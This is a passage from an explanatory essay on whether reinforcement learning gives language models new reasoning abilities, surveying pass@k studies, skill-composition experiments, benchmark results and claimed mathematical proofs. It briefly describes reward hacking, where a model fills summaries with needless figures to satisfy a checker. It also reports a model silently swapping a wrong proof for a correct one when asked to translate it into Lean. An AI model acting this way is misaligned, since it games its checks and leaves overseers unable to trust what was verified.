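Lucky guesses don't explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved, and found that a base model had at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. The programming results showed the same pattern, and a program that passes a whole set of tests is unlikely to be a guess. The trained models' answers are less varied, but this explains only part of the difference. When the researchers raised the temperature to restore variety, the trained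 model improved slightly but still fell behind the base model.

The trained models also solved almost no problems that the base models could not. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, one base model solved 23. After training it solved 19, all of them among the original 23. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its base model had solved all but one of these. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, as developers practised it then, makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but does not extend its reasoning.

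Distillation, in which a small model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, did raise the small model's score, however many attempts it was given. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that new reasoning has to come from outside the model. But the stronger model in their test, DeepSeek-R1, had itself been trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show where R1 got its better methods.

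Even if Yue and colleagues are right, models can still improve a great deal. The base model could solve 69 per cent of the new problems in 256 attempts, and after the longest training it solved 28 per cent on the first attempt. Closing half of that gap would raise the first-attempt score to nearly 50 per cent, even if the model solved no problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts. Most users ask a question once and read one answer, so they would notice that improvement and wouldn't care whether it counted as a new ability.

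### Whether a very rare success counts as an ability

A base model's ability to find a solution does not by itself show that training added nothing new, because it also matters how many attempts the model needed. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a program that typed random tokens would eventually find every correct solution. They reply that their base models needed only 128 or 1,024 attempts, which is a practical number. That is a fair defence of their results, but the boundary they measure still depends on how many attempts they allow.

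Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts. At 16,384 tokens per attempt, the maximum in their tests, finding one solution could take 16 billion tokens. Without a verifier, somebody would have to pick it out from 999,999 failures. For practical purposes, this model can't solve the problem, so training it to do so reliably would give it a new ability.

No finite number of failed attempts can show that a model's chance of solving a problem is zero rather than very small. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a success rate of about 1 per cent. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, therefore asks only whether a model succeeds often enough for training to find the successes within a realistic budget.

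Training can also reach an unlikely solution in stages. Suppose a problem requires five unusual steps, each of which the model takes 1 per cent of the time. The model will take all five only once in ten billion attempts, which is too rarely for a training run to reward the full solution. But easier problems might reward the steps separately, until the model takes each one 90 per cent of the time. If the steps then combine without further help, the model will solve the original problem 59 per cent of the time. Each adjustment only made the model do more of something it already did, but together they led to a solution it would almost never have produced before. Experiments can test whether steps learned separately do combine.

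### Combining skills the model already has

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 functions that alter a string of characters and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes repeated neighbouring letters, turning "aab" into "ab". Llama 3.1 8B first learned what each function does from worked solutions. In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names and practised with a reward for correct final answers. The researchers then tested the model on chains of functions that they had left out of the second stage.

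A model trained only on single functions reached about 90 per cent accuracy on them but stayed near zero on chains of three or more. A model that was also trained on chains of two improved from 5 to about 30 per cent on chains of three and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four, although it was not trained on either length.

On the easier problems (single functions and chains of two), the trained model's pass@k lead shrank with more attempts, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. On chains of five, it grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Before this training, more than half of the model's failures on chains of three came from ignoring the chain altogether. A model trained on chains of two no longer made that mistake, and its remaining errors mostly came from getting a single function wrong.

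The practice problems alone don't explain the improvement. Yuan and colleagues trained another copy to imitate correct solutions to the same two-function problems. It reached only 15 per cent on chains of two, compared with 64 per cent with reinforcement learning, and never got above 2.6 per cent on chains of three.

This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can teach a new concept, because Llama had presumably seen many nested function calls in the computer code it was pretrained on. Yuan and colleagues also acknowledge that real reasoning rarely divides into such clearly separate skills.

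Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models recombined skills in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic on given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, and could use new arrangements of operations. They learned evenly balanced calculations such as (a + b) × (c − d) before lopsided ones, and they remained unreliable when most of the operations were on the right-hand side, as in a − (b × (c − d)).

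*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less encouraging result, which it describes as in tension with that of Yuan and colleagues. Each problem was a chain of calculations in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps round like the hours on a clock. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five calculations greatly improved models that had first seen worked examples of two-calculation chains. Models that had not seen those examples did not improve, even though they could do each calculation separately.

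A plausible explanation is that the two experiments gave the models different amounts to learn from. The model in the string experiment practised chains of two, which it could already solve sometimes. A model that starts with chains of three to five and no examples may fail on every attempt, leaving all its advantages at zero. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) supports this. On chains of four string functions, a model that went straight to reinforcement learning stayed below 3 per cent. Another model reached about 40 per cent after being shown worked chains, and reinforcement learning then raised that to 50 per cent with half the token budget.

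Qu found the same thing in experiments with three small language models. Some models could reliably carry out every part of a task but learned nothing from practising the whole, because none of their attempts succeeded. A modest number of worked examples combining the parts was enough for them to start learning. So I was too optimistic in my five-step example when I assumed that models combine separate skills without help.

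Qu suggests testing a model before training it, to see how often it solves the whole problem and whether it can do each part. If it sometimes solves the problem, it can probably learn to solve it reliably through reinforcement learning alone. If it can do the parts but never solves the whole problem, it first needs easier combinations or worked examples. If it can't do the parts, it needs to learn those. Qu warns that a model that solves the whole problem but fails on the supposed parts may have memorised the answer or found a shortcut.

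### Practising at the edge of what a model can do

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained their own 100-million-parameter models so that they would know which skills the models had before reinforcement learning. The pretraining data was 10 billion tokens of computer-generated word problems that required between 2 and 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty, and counted a solution as correct only if both its steps and its answer were right.

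On problems with up to 10 operations, reinforcement learning improved the model's results on the first attempt but did not raise the share it solved within 128 attempts, whatever it practised on. On longer problems, practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised the share solved within 128 attempts by up to 42 per cent. Practice on problems too far beyond the base model's range did not produce these gains.

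This probably explains most of the conflict between the earlier results. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers heavily, so the base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts. Yuan and colleagues used functions that appear nowhere in ordinary text, so the models had much more left to learn.

The models also needed some exposure to a problem's setting during pretraining. A calculation about animals in a zoo can have the same structure as one about teachers in a school, but the setting is different. For a second setting, Zhang and colleagues included only the simplest problems in pretraining, those with two operations. When these made up 0.1 per cent of the data or less, reinforcement learning did not carry the model's skills over to the new setting. At 1 per cent it did, even for problems with 20 operations. A small share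 of the data can therefore be enough, though 1 per cent of 10 billion tokens is still 100 million tokens.

Adding an intermediate stage of ordinary training before reinforcement learning, using problems near the limit of the model's ability, also helped. With the same computing power, the combination did 10.8 per cent better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

Harder problems become useful for training as a model improves. In the string experiment, training on chains of two raised success on chains of four from 1 to 15 per cent. At a 1 per cent success rate, a group of eight attempts has an 8 per cent chance of containing at least one success. At 15 per cent, the chance is 73 per cent. Chains of four would therefore have been nearly useless as practice at the start but good practice after the first round. Comparing the base model with a model trained for one round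 can't show how much several rounds would improve it.

Cai and colleagues trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those near the limit of its ability. A stronger model wrote solutions to 20 of these, and the smaller model trained on the solutions before reinforcement learning. Averaged over the models and three sets of competition problems, the share solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

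That second average combines large gains and large losses. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 at 256 attempts from 12 to 37 per cent, but cut Llama's score on MATH500 from 74 to 55 per cent. Reinforcement learning can therefore expand or narrow the range of problems a model solves, depending on the model and the test.

After training with the three-round method, the models could solve 226 of the 538 problems that the base models could not. But 350 problems were still unsolved, because the models could no longer solve 38 that they had been able to solve before. The gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone, since the stronger model's solutions brought in outside knowledge. Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model got only 15 per cent of MATH500 right at the first attempt, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct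 got 50 per cent. Something in the test, perhaps a limit on the length of answers, may have lowered the reasoning model's score, and training may have helped mainly by teaching the model to work around it.

Longer training without a teacher may also work. Cai and colleagues cite the 2025 ProRL experiments as evidence that long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve, a question Yue and colleagues had left open.

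Results are much worse when a problem requires a method that the model has not practised in any form. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often got more than 69 per cent right on separate mathematical skills after reinforcement learning, but they usually failed to combine two of them and scored near zero when a problem called for a new strategy. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better results in programming. Models learned to write simulations that they could almost never write before, and they could combine what they had learned. The paper attributes the difference to how programs fit together, since a programmer can often merge two working modules without new reasoning. But the models still scored near zero when a simulation involved a new kind of behaviour, such as a perfectly repeating path.

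These low scores show that practice on some kinds of problem did not teach the models strategies for another kind. They leave open whether a model could learn those strategies by practising the new kind directly, starting with cases easy enough for it to solve occasionally.

### Tasks that no program can check

Much language-based work has no verifier, so its prospects depend partly on whether skills from mathematics and programming carry over. Some skills do transfer. Yuan and colleagues gave three-number Countdown puzzles to a model that had practised combining string functions, and it solved 35 per cent of them, against 17 per cent for a model without that practice. The first model had never practised Countdown with reinforcement learning, but it had already learned the puzzle's basic skills. A model without those skills failed completely.

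*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills, but practising the separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them. For example, an AI office assistant that can search a database and edit a calendar may still fail to use a search result to move the right meeting.

These experiments all measure transfer from one checkable task to another, so they can't show whether practice in mathematics helps a model write a tactful letter. It might, because keeping track of conditions and checking one's work are useful in writing a contract as well as a proof, and pretraining on so much prose should have supplied the basic writing skills. But tact isn't a series of steps leading to a right answer, and a model could get better at proofs while its letters stayed the same or got worse.

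Developers can check parts of such work. For example, a program can confirm that every figure in a summary appears in the original report. But a model rewarded only for this might fill its summaries with unnecessary figures, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues reduced reward hacking in their arithmetic problems by rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. They could do this because they had a full record of the right steps, which doesn't exist for a letter.

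In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton propose taking the reward from the consequences of a model's actions, which would free the model from the limits of human raters. They imagine systems that act over months or years and learn from measurable results. A fitness system might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and one that teaches Spanish from exam marks. The user would choose the goal and give feedback on whether the measurements reflected it.

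Yue and colleagues are sceptical about current methods but see this as a promising direction. They attribute the difference between language models and game-playing programs partly to the enormous number of possible texts. Random text would almost never earn a reward, so a language model has to start from what it learned in pretraining. But this also keeps it close to familiar reasoning, because most of what it writes outside that reasoning is nonsense. In most current training, the model also submits a single answer and is graded on it. If it could act, see what happened and try again, it might find solutions that it would not have written in a single attempt.

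In office work, it is hard to get enough results to learn from. A model can attempt an equation eight times and have every attempt marked within minutes, but a firm can't send the same client eight versions of a letter and compare her reactions. It sends one, waits perhaps a week for a reply, and then has to guess how much the wording influenced it.

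## Problems whose answers were not in the training data

Most of the experiments on reinforcement learning used small models that researchers could compare before and after training. Outsiders can't do this with the largest commercial models, but they can test one on a problem that had no published answer when the model's training ended. A correct answer can't have been copied from the training data, but what else it shows depends on how closely the problem resembles those used in training.

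### Games without instructions

In March 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that François Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players must find out what their actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to get there. The games assume only very basic knowledge, such as that an object remains the same object after it moves. People can solve all of the games, but the best model at launch scored 0.50 per cent.

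In September, OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI announced a score of 99.9 per cent. Both figures come from ARC Prize's tests of the same model, but the tests used different harnesses, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, which produced the lower score, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, which produced the higher one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condenses the history when that gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

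The lower figure is the right one for comparing models from different companies, because they all use the same harness. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on that harness. The higher figure is better evidence of what Astra can do when its memory works as its developers intended. OpenAI had already reported that similar changes tripled Sol's scores (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Some of the failures in March may therefore have been failures of memory, which makes 0.50 per cent a poor measure of how far the games were from anyone's training data.

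With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so it did not win by trying everything. ARC Prize set the baseline by asking about 500 members of the public to play and taking the median number of actions on each level. Astra also wrote notes in its own compact code, recording where objects were and which moves to make next.

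If the games were far from Astra's training examples, these results would refute the claim that models answer well only close to those examples. But a new game may just combine familiar mechanics. If designers built each game from three of forty basic mechanics, such as locked doors, moving guards and rotating arms, there would be 9,880 possible combinations. A developer who had studied the public games could write a program to generate ten thousand more and train a model on them with reinforcement learning, which suits games because winning is easy to check. That training would cover every mechanic in a hidden test game, and probably the combination too.

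Chollet worried about this with single tasks, and a score doesn't show how much of this practice a model has had. Such practice would also make the comparison with people unfair, since the human players were new to the games.

Changing a test's format is one way to check whether a model's skill transfers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on the first ARC-AGI test, which uses static puzzles on coloured grids, but a preview version scored only 0.37 per cent on the interactive games in March. Very little of its skill with grids seems to have carried over, though the harness may have understated its ability. Astra's result would mean more if Astra also did well on the next ARC-AGI test on the day of its release. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it has general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

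### From exam questions to open problems

The same doubt about practice applies to FrontierMath, a collection of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research institute Epoch AI. The hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level. The best model solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025, and Astra solved 97.6 per cent in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. The original had 50 problems and the corrected version has 43, after Epoch AI found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 was faulty, and no model could get credit for a faulty problem, a perfect solver would have scored 58 per cent. The corrections therefore explain little of the rise. OpenAI's funding of the first version, which Epoch AI discloses, may matter more, because it makes other tests of OpenAI's models more valuable.

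Keeping the problems unpublished prevents a model from memorising the answers, but the methods for solving them are in textbooks and papers. A developer can also train a model on thousands of other hard problems with definite answers. Success on Tier 4 therefore shows that a model can apply advanced mathematics to questions it has not seen, but not that it can find something the question writers did not know.

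Open problems test whether a model can find answers that were not in its training data, provided that the problems really are open. In 2025, OpenAI researchers claimed or suggested that GPT-5 had solved some, but The Decoder reports that it had only found existing solutions in the literature. In early 2026, a test called First Proof avoided this by using ten research problems whose solutions the organisers withheld. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI judged that at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct, and withdrew its confidence in another after experts found it wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its staff sometimes suggested strategies for the model to retry and, for some problems, picked the best of several attempts.

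### An 80-year-old conjecture

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with a spacing of one, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at distance one, which gives about 2n pairs. Each point far enough from the edge also has twelve others at distance five, four along the grid lines and eight at an angle, because 5² = 3² + 4². Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into one, which gives about 6n pairs. With more points, one can choose a distance that gives each point even more neighbours.

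Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. If we write the largest possible number of pairs as n^(1+e), he expected e to shrink towards zero as n grows. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved this by finding an infinite family of arrangements for which e never falls below a fixed positive number. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that the mathematician Will Sawin later put that number at 0.014. The practical gain is tiny, since n^0.014 only reaches 2 when n is about 3 × 10^21, but the conjecture was about n growing without limit.

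OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, nine of whom signed a 19-page companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, called the result "a milestone in AI mathematics".

The training data did not contain the answer, but it did contain much of what the proof needed. The model's 18-page argument uses a deep theorem that other mathematicians had already proved. A later project showed how much the theorem contributed by translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The translation ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library did not yet contain the theorem and the project had to derive it from first principles.

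Sendhil Mullainathan, who also worked on the planetary-orbit experiment, calls the refutation a genuine conceptual advance. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a *Science and Technology Daily* article based on reporting in *Nature*, he thinks the model introduced some new, small-scale abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force. He adds that it brought together ideas already in the mathematical literature and did not make the kind of leap that Einstein made.

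That description seems fair, and it would also fit most good papers by human mathematicians. Nobody listed the known parts before the model started, so we can't say whether its abstractions added to them or only rearranged them.

### How often it happens

One refutation can't show how likely a model is to solve the next problem, particularly when a company chooses which successes to announce. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more systematic test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. He estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

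Five models each had one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. They had no internet access but could search an offline collection of mathematics papers. They had to submit a complete proof or disproof in Lean. Astra solved two of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and various set-ups. Across all attempts it solved five problems:

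| Problem number | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, of which the 14 successful ones account for at most about $5,400. Astra solved two problems on every attempt and three on some attempts, while all 172 attempts on the rest failed. These failures don't show that Astra can't solve the other problems, because it tried most of them only two to five times. Some attempts may also have failed because Astra had to write the proof in Lean, which can take far more effort than finding the proof.

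The list has since shrunk quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of manuscripts by OpenAI. Every model Epoch had tested was trained on data that ended by June 2026, before any of these solutions, so this evidence is unusually clean. It supports two conclusions that people in this dispute tend to treat as incompatible. Models can prove things nobody had proved before, and the best model Epoch tested still failed on most of the hard problems it tried.

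### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a much more famous result in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f, with ∇ · u = 0.

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how strongly it resists flowing) and f any outside force. Viscosity smooths the flow, while the term (u · ∇)u, which describes the fluid carrying its own motion along, can concentrate it. For about ninety years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down in a finite time, with speeds growing without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's model gave a proof that breakdown can happen if a suitable smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version of the question that the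 prize rules allow. The proof does not cover a fluid with no outside force.

A large group of AI agents searched for about 88 hours, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that translating the result into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours. The construction built on a method that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed in 2023 for related equations.

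The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to work on a neighbouring problem, suggested that his sessions might have become training data. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. The company said that its proofs differed significantly from his, though it initially could not rule out that data from his use of its products had helped to improve its models. Outsiders can be sure that no published proof existed, but while the training data is private, they can't tell whether the model had seen unpublished work leading up to one.

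The proof also has an unusual verification problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean version does not match the written one. At one point, the written proof controls the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs m + 5 and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both result and method.

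A simple example from the same paper shows how this can happen. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Bastounis and colleagues gave Astra a wrong proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a correct proof using the right factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². Lean accepted that proof, but this is no evidence for the argument Astra had been asked to translate.

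Bastounis and colleagues do not claim OpenAI's written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code represents a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. One correct proof is enough for the question of training data. Mathematicians who want to learn from the result also need the written version to be right, and in early November they were still trying to follow it. The Clay Institute will not consider awarding the prize until at least two years after the proof appears in a suitable publication.

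### 722 manuscripts and a theory of particles

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three of them a day later because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others. A company representative told Retraction Watch that about half of the results had been released without full verification (Fakti, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*).

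Mathematicians want to know whether a result is important as well as whether it is correct. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked through thirty of the manuscripts in his own field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean check. The total of 722 is therefore a poor measure of how many important new results there are. But even if most of the unchecked manuscripts are wrong or dull, the checked ones still contain theorems that no person had proved.

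OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October, including one related to another Clay Institute prize problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, but nobody had proved that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI's model produced a proof that it is. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, a committee of five physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the right problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November. OpenAI had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee does not claim to understand fully.

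The proof extends techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that "ten Balabans" would have finished the proof by the 1990s. On his account, the model did an enormous amount of skilled work using an approach that a person had already outlined.

### A disputed enzyme

It can be hard to tell what a model contributed to a laboratory discovery. Reuters reported in September 2026 that Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system. But a research group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

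The two accounts can both be true, because "helping to discover" covers anything from proposing the central idea to analysing data that someone else collected. If the Copenhagen group is right, the people who had done the work gave Claude crucial information that was not in its training data. The case would then be evidence that a model can make good use of what a user tells it. Crediting Claude with more would require the full record of what the researchers told it and what it suggested that they had not already thought of.

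### Sutton on recognising a good idea

Some critics accept most of these results but still argue that language models have a limit. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He argues that a model that only imitates examples can produce variations but can't tell which of its new ideas are good. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* quotes his joke about a paper whose good parts are not novel and whose novel parts are not good.

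Sutton exempts systems that can test their output. The systems he considers capable of true discovery include AlphaProof and even Claude Code, a programming assistant built on a language model that can run the code it writes. An unsigned commentary, The Context's *Sutton Says Supervised Generative AI Can't Discover. Half of That Holds*, objects that including such systems undermines his opening claim, since a language model does the inventing in them. This is a fair criticism of his wording, but it doesn't refute his argument about what a model can do without a way to evaluate its output.

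The recent mathematical results mostly fit the argument. Astra could test its Erdős proofs in Lean as it worked, and the withdrawn manuscripts show that errors get through when checking is incomplete. But Epoch gave the same checker to four other models, and none of them solved anything. Evaluation is of little use if a system never produces an idea worth keeping, so the quality of its ideas matters as much. A model may also learn to notice its own mistakes during reinforcement learning, and so do some of the evaluation itself. Since OpenAI has disclosed little about how its model refuted Erdős's conjecture, nobody outside the company can say how much external checking it needed.

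Sutton says imitation "can be extremely useful" when it is faster, cheaper or easier to customise than the thing it imitates, and points out that a summary should not contain new facts. Someone can therefore accept his whole argument about science and still expect language models to change a lot of office work.

### Zahavy on new premises

In the position paper "LLMs can't jump", Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind sees a different limit, in the kinds of reasoning that language models can do. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains that he distinguishes three kinds. Deduction draws conclusions from premises, induction finds patterns in data, and abduction proposes a cause for something surprising. Zahavy grants that models can deduce, generalise and choose between known explanations, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease,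 but argues that they cannot invent a kind of explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

Zahavy's example is general relativity. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every observation. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had blamed on an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had little error to reduce, and it could have dealt with that by adding a planet. Einstein started instead by imagining a person in free fall, who would not feel her own weight. Zahavy thinks a language model might derive the theory from Einstein's assumptions but could not have come up with those assumptions.

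None of the mathematical results refutes this, because in each case the axioms and the question were given from the start. The abstractions that Mullainathan saw in the Erdős proof may be a small step toward what Zahavy has in mind. ARC-AGI-3 comes closer, since Astra had to guess the hidden rules of a game from a few observations. But the designers built those rules from simple notions that any player already has, and the game shows immediately whether a guess was wrong.

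The historical argument is weaker than it looks. Einstein did have an error to work on, but it was a contradiction between two successful theories rather than a mismatch with astronomical data. Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance, while Einstein's special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light. A program could detect such a contradiction without new measurements. It could also earn a reward for finding a simpler theory that covers more, and Mullainathan has proposed judging AI systems on simplicity and explanatory scope as well as accuracy. Zahavy himself thinks models could advance by trying things out in simulated worlds, so the limit he describes applies to current methods rather than to machines in general.

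There is little direct evidence for or against Zahavy's main claim. Machina Mirabilis, a model whose training text ends in 1900, once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, even when its maker described the thought experiments to it. Because the model is limited, this result only weakly supports Zahavy's claim.

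### Collins on new language

In *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language*, the sociologist of science Harry Collins makes a social version of the argument. He accepts that computers can make discoveries, including some that no human could make, in closed domains, where people already agree on the objects and rules. His examples are chess, protein folding and mathematical problems. But much of science happens before a domain is closed, while researchers are still deciding what to measure and what counts as a result. In the 1980s, a program called BACON supposedly rediscovered Kepler's laws, but its makers had given it data that already fitted those laws, whereas Kepler had to work out which observations mattered.

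Collins thinks that this work depends on new language, and that language belongs to groups. Scientists learn how to talk about an unfamiliar problem by arguing and working with each other. A language model can imitate a group's existing language because so much of it is on the internet, but it does not take part when a small group of specialists invents new language.

If the Copenhagen group is right in the enzyme dispute, people had spent years deciding what to study before Claude saw any of it, which fits his account well. The reaction to OpenAI's proofs also fits. Mathematicians at the Royal Society in October complained that the papers were almost impossible for people to follow, and a proof that nobody understands gives mathematicians no new concepts to work with.

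Inventing words does not seem to be the obstacle. Astra made up a notation for its games, though no one else had to adopt it. Collins's stronger point is that models don't take part in a community, but that could change. According to an OpenAI statement reproduced in Human Progress, the Erdős refutation has already inspired further work, so specialists can take up a result that came from a model. Researchers also talk to these systems every day and may start using terms or distinctions the systems suggest. If Collins is right, models lack a role in laboratories and seminars, and more training text alone would not give them one.

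### What remains of the five claims

Models can do more than copy their training data. Astra has produced verified solutions to Erdős problems, and it could not have memorised these solutions because they did not exist when its training ended.

The claim that models cannot surpass the people who wrote their data is also false for mathematics. Experts had written about the unit distance problem for eighty years without settling it, and then OpenAI's Astra did. Silver and Sutton's narrower claim, that imitation alone won't produce superhuman ability, is still plausible. Astra's success isn't evidence against it, because OpenAI says it trained Astra with reinforcement learning.

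Models clearly don't need a near-copy of a question in their training data to answer it well, but they may still need training examples that are close in a looser sense. Every problem in this section belongs to a field with a large literature or has a format that developers could train models on, and nobody measured beforehand how far it was from the training data. All of these results are consistent with accuracy falling gradually as that distance grows, as in the frequency studies.

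The evidence also doesn't rule out the idea that models recombine known parts without adding new ones, partly because that idea is so hard to refute. The Erdős, Navier–Stokes and Yang–Mills proofs all build on methods that people had already published. But if recombination can settle questions that specialists could not answer for decades, it is a much weaker limit than the phrase "only recombines" suggests, and it gives little reason to expect only small advances.

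The strongest claim is that models cannot form new concepts. No result so far contradicts it, but few have tested it. Solving the other half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is still open, might be a test. It requires a proof that the theory predicts no massless particles, and Witten thinks no earlier work like Balaban's exists for a model to build on. He guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

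## The supply of training data and the measured pace of progress

Even if models can solve open problems, progress could slow as developers run out of human text to train them on. The argument for small steps implies that it will. Whether it does depends on how much a model gains from extra text and whether other kinds of data can replace human text.

### What a model gains from more text

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its amount of training data. To find one, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens each. Their formula is

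L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, the average of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 20 per cent would have a loss of about 1.6. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants the researchers fitted to their results. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can be certain which word follows "My sister's name is". A/N^α is the extra loss from having too few parameters to capture every pattern in the text, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

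In the original fit, E = 1.69, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, so the data term is about 0.16 for 1.5 trillion tokens and about 0.08 for 15 trillion. Ten times the data roughly halves the term, which is already small compared with the floor of 1.69. Halving it again would take about 150 trillion tokens.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later corrected these constants. They reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published chart and found that the fitted formula did not match them, mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early and the original paper had rounded β. Their fit has a floor of 1.82 and a data term that falls from 0.073 to 0.032 over the same range, so the curve has the same shape but leaves even less to gain from more data. Both fits are uncertain at this scale, because 15 trillion tokens is thirty times the largest amount in the experiments.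 *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it is extrapolated to larger training runs.

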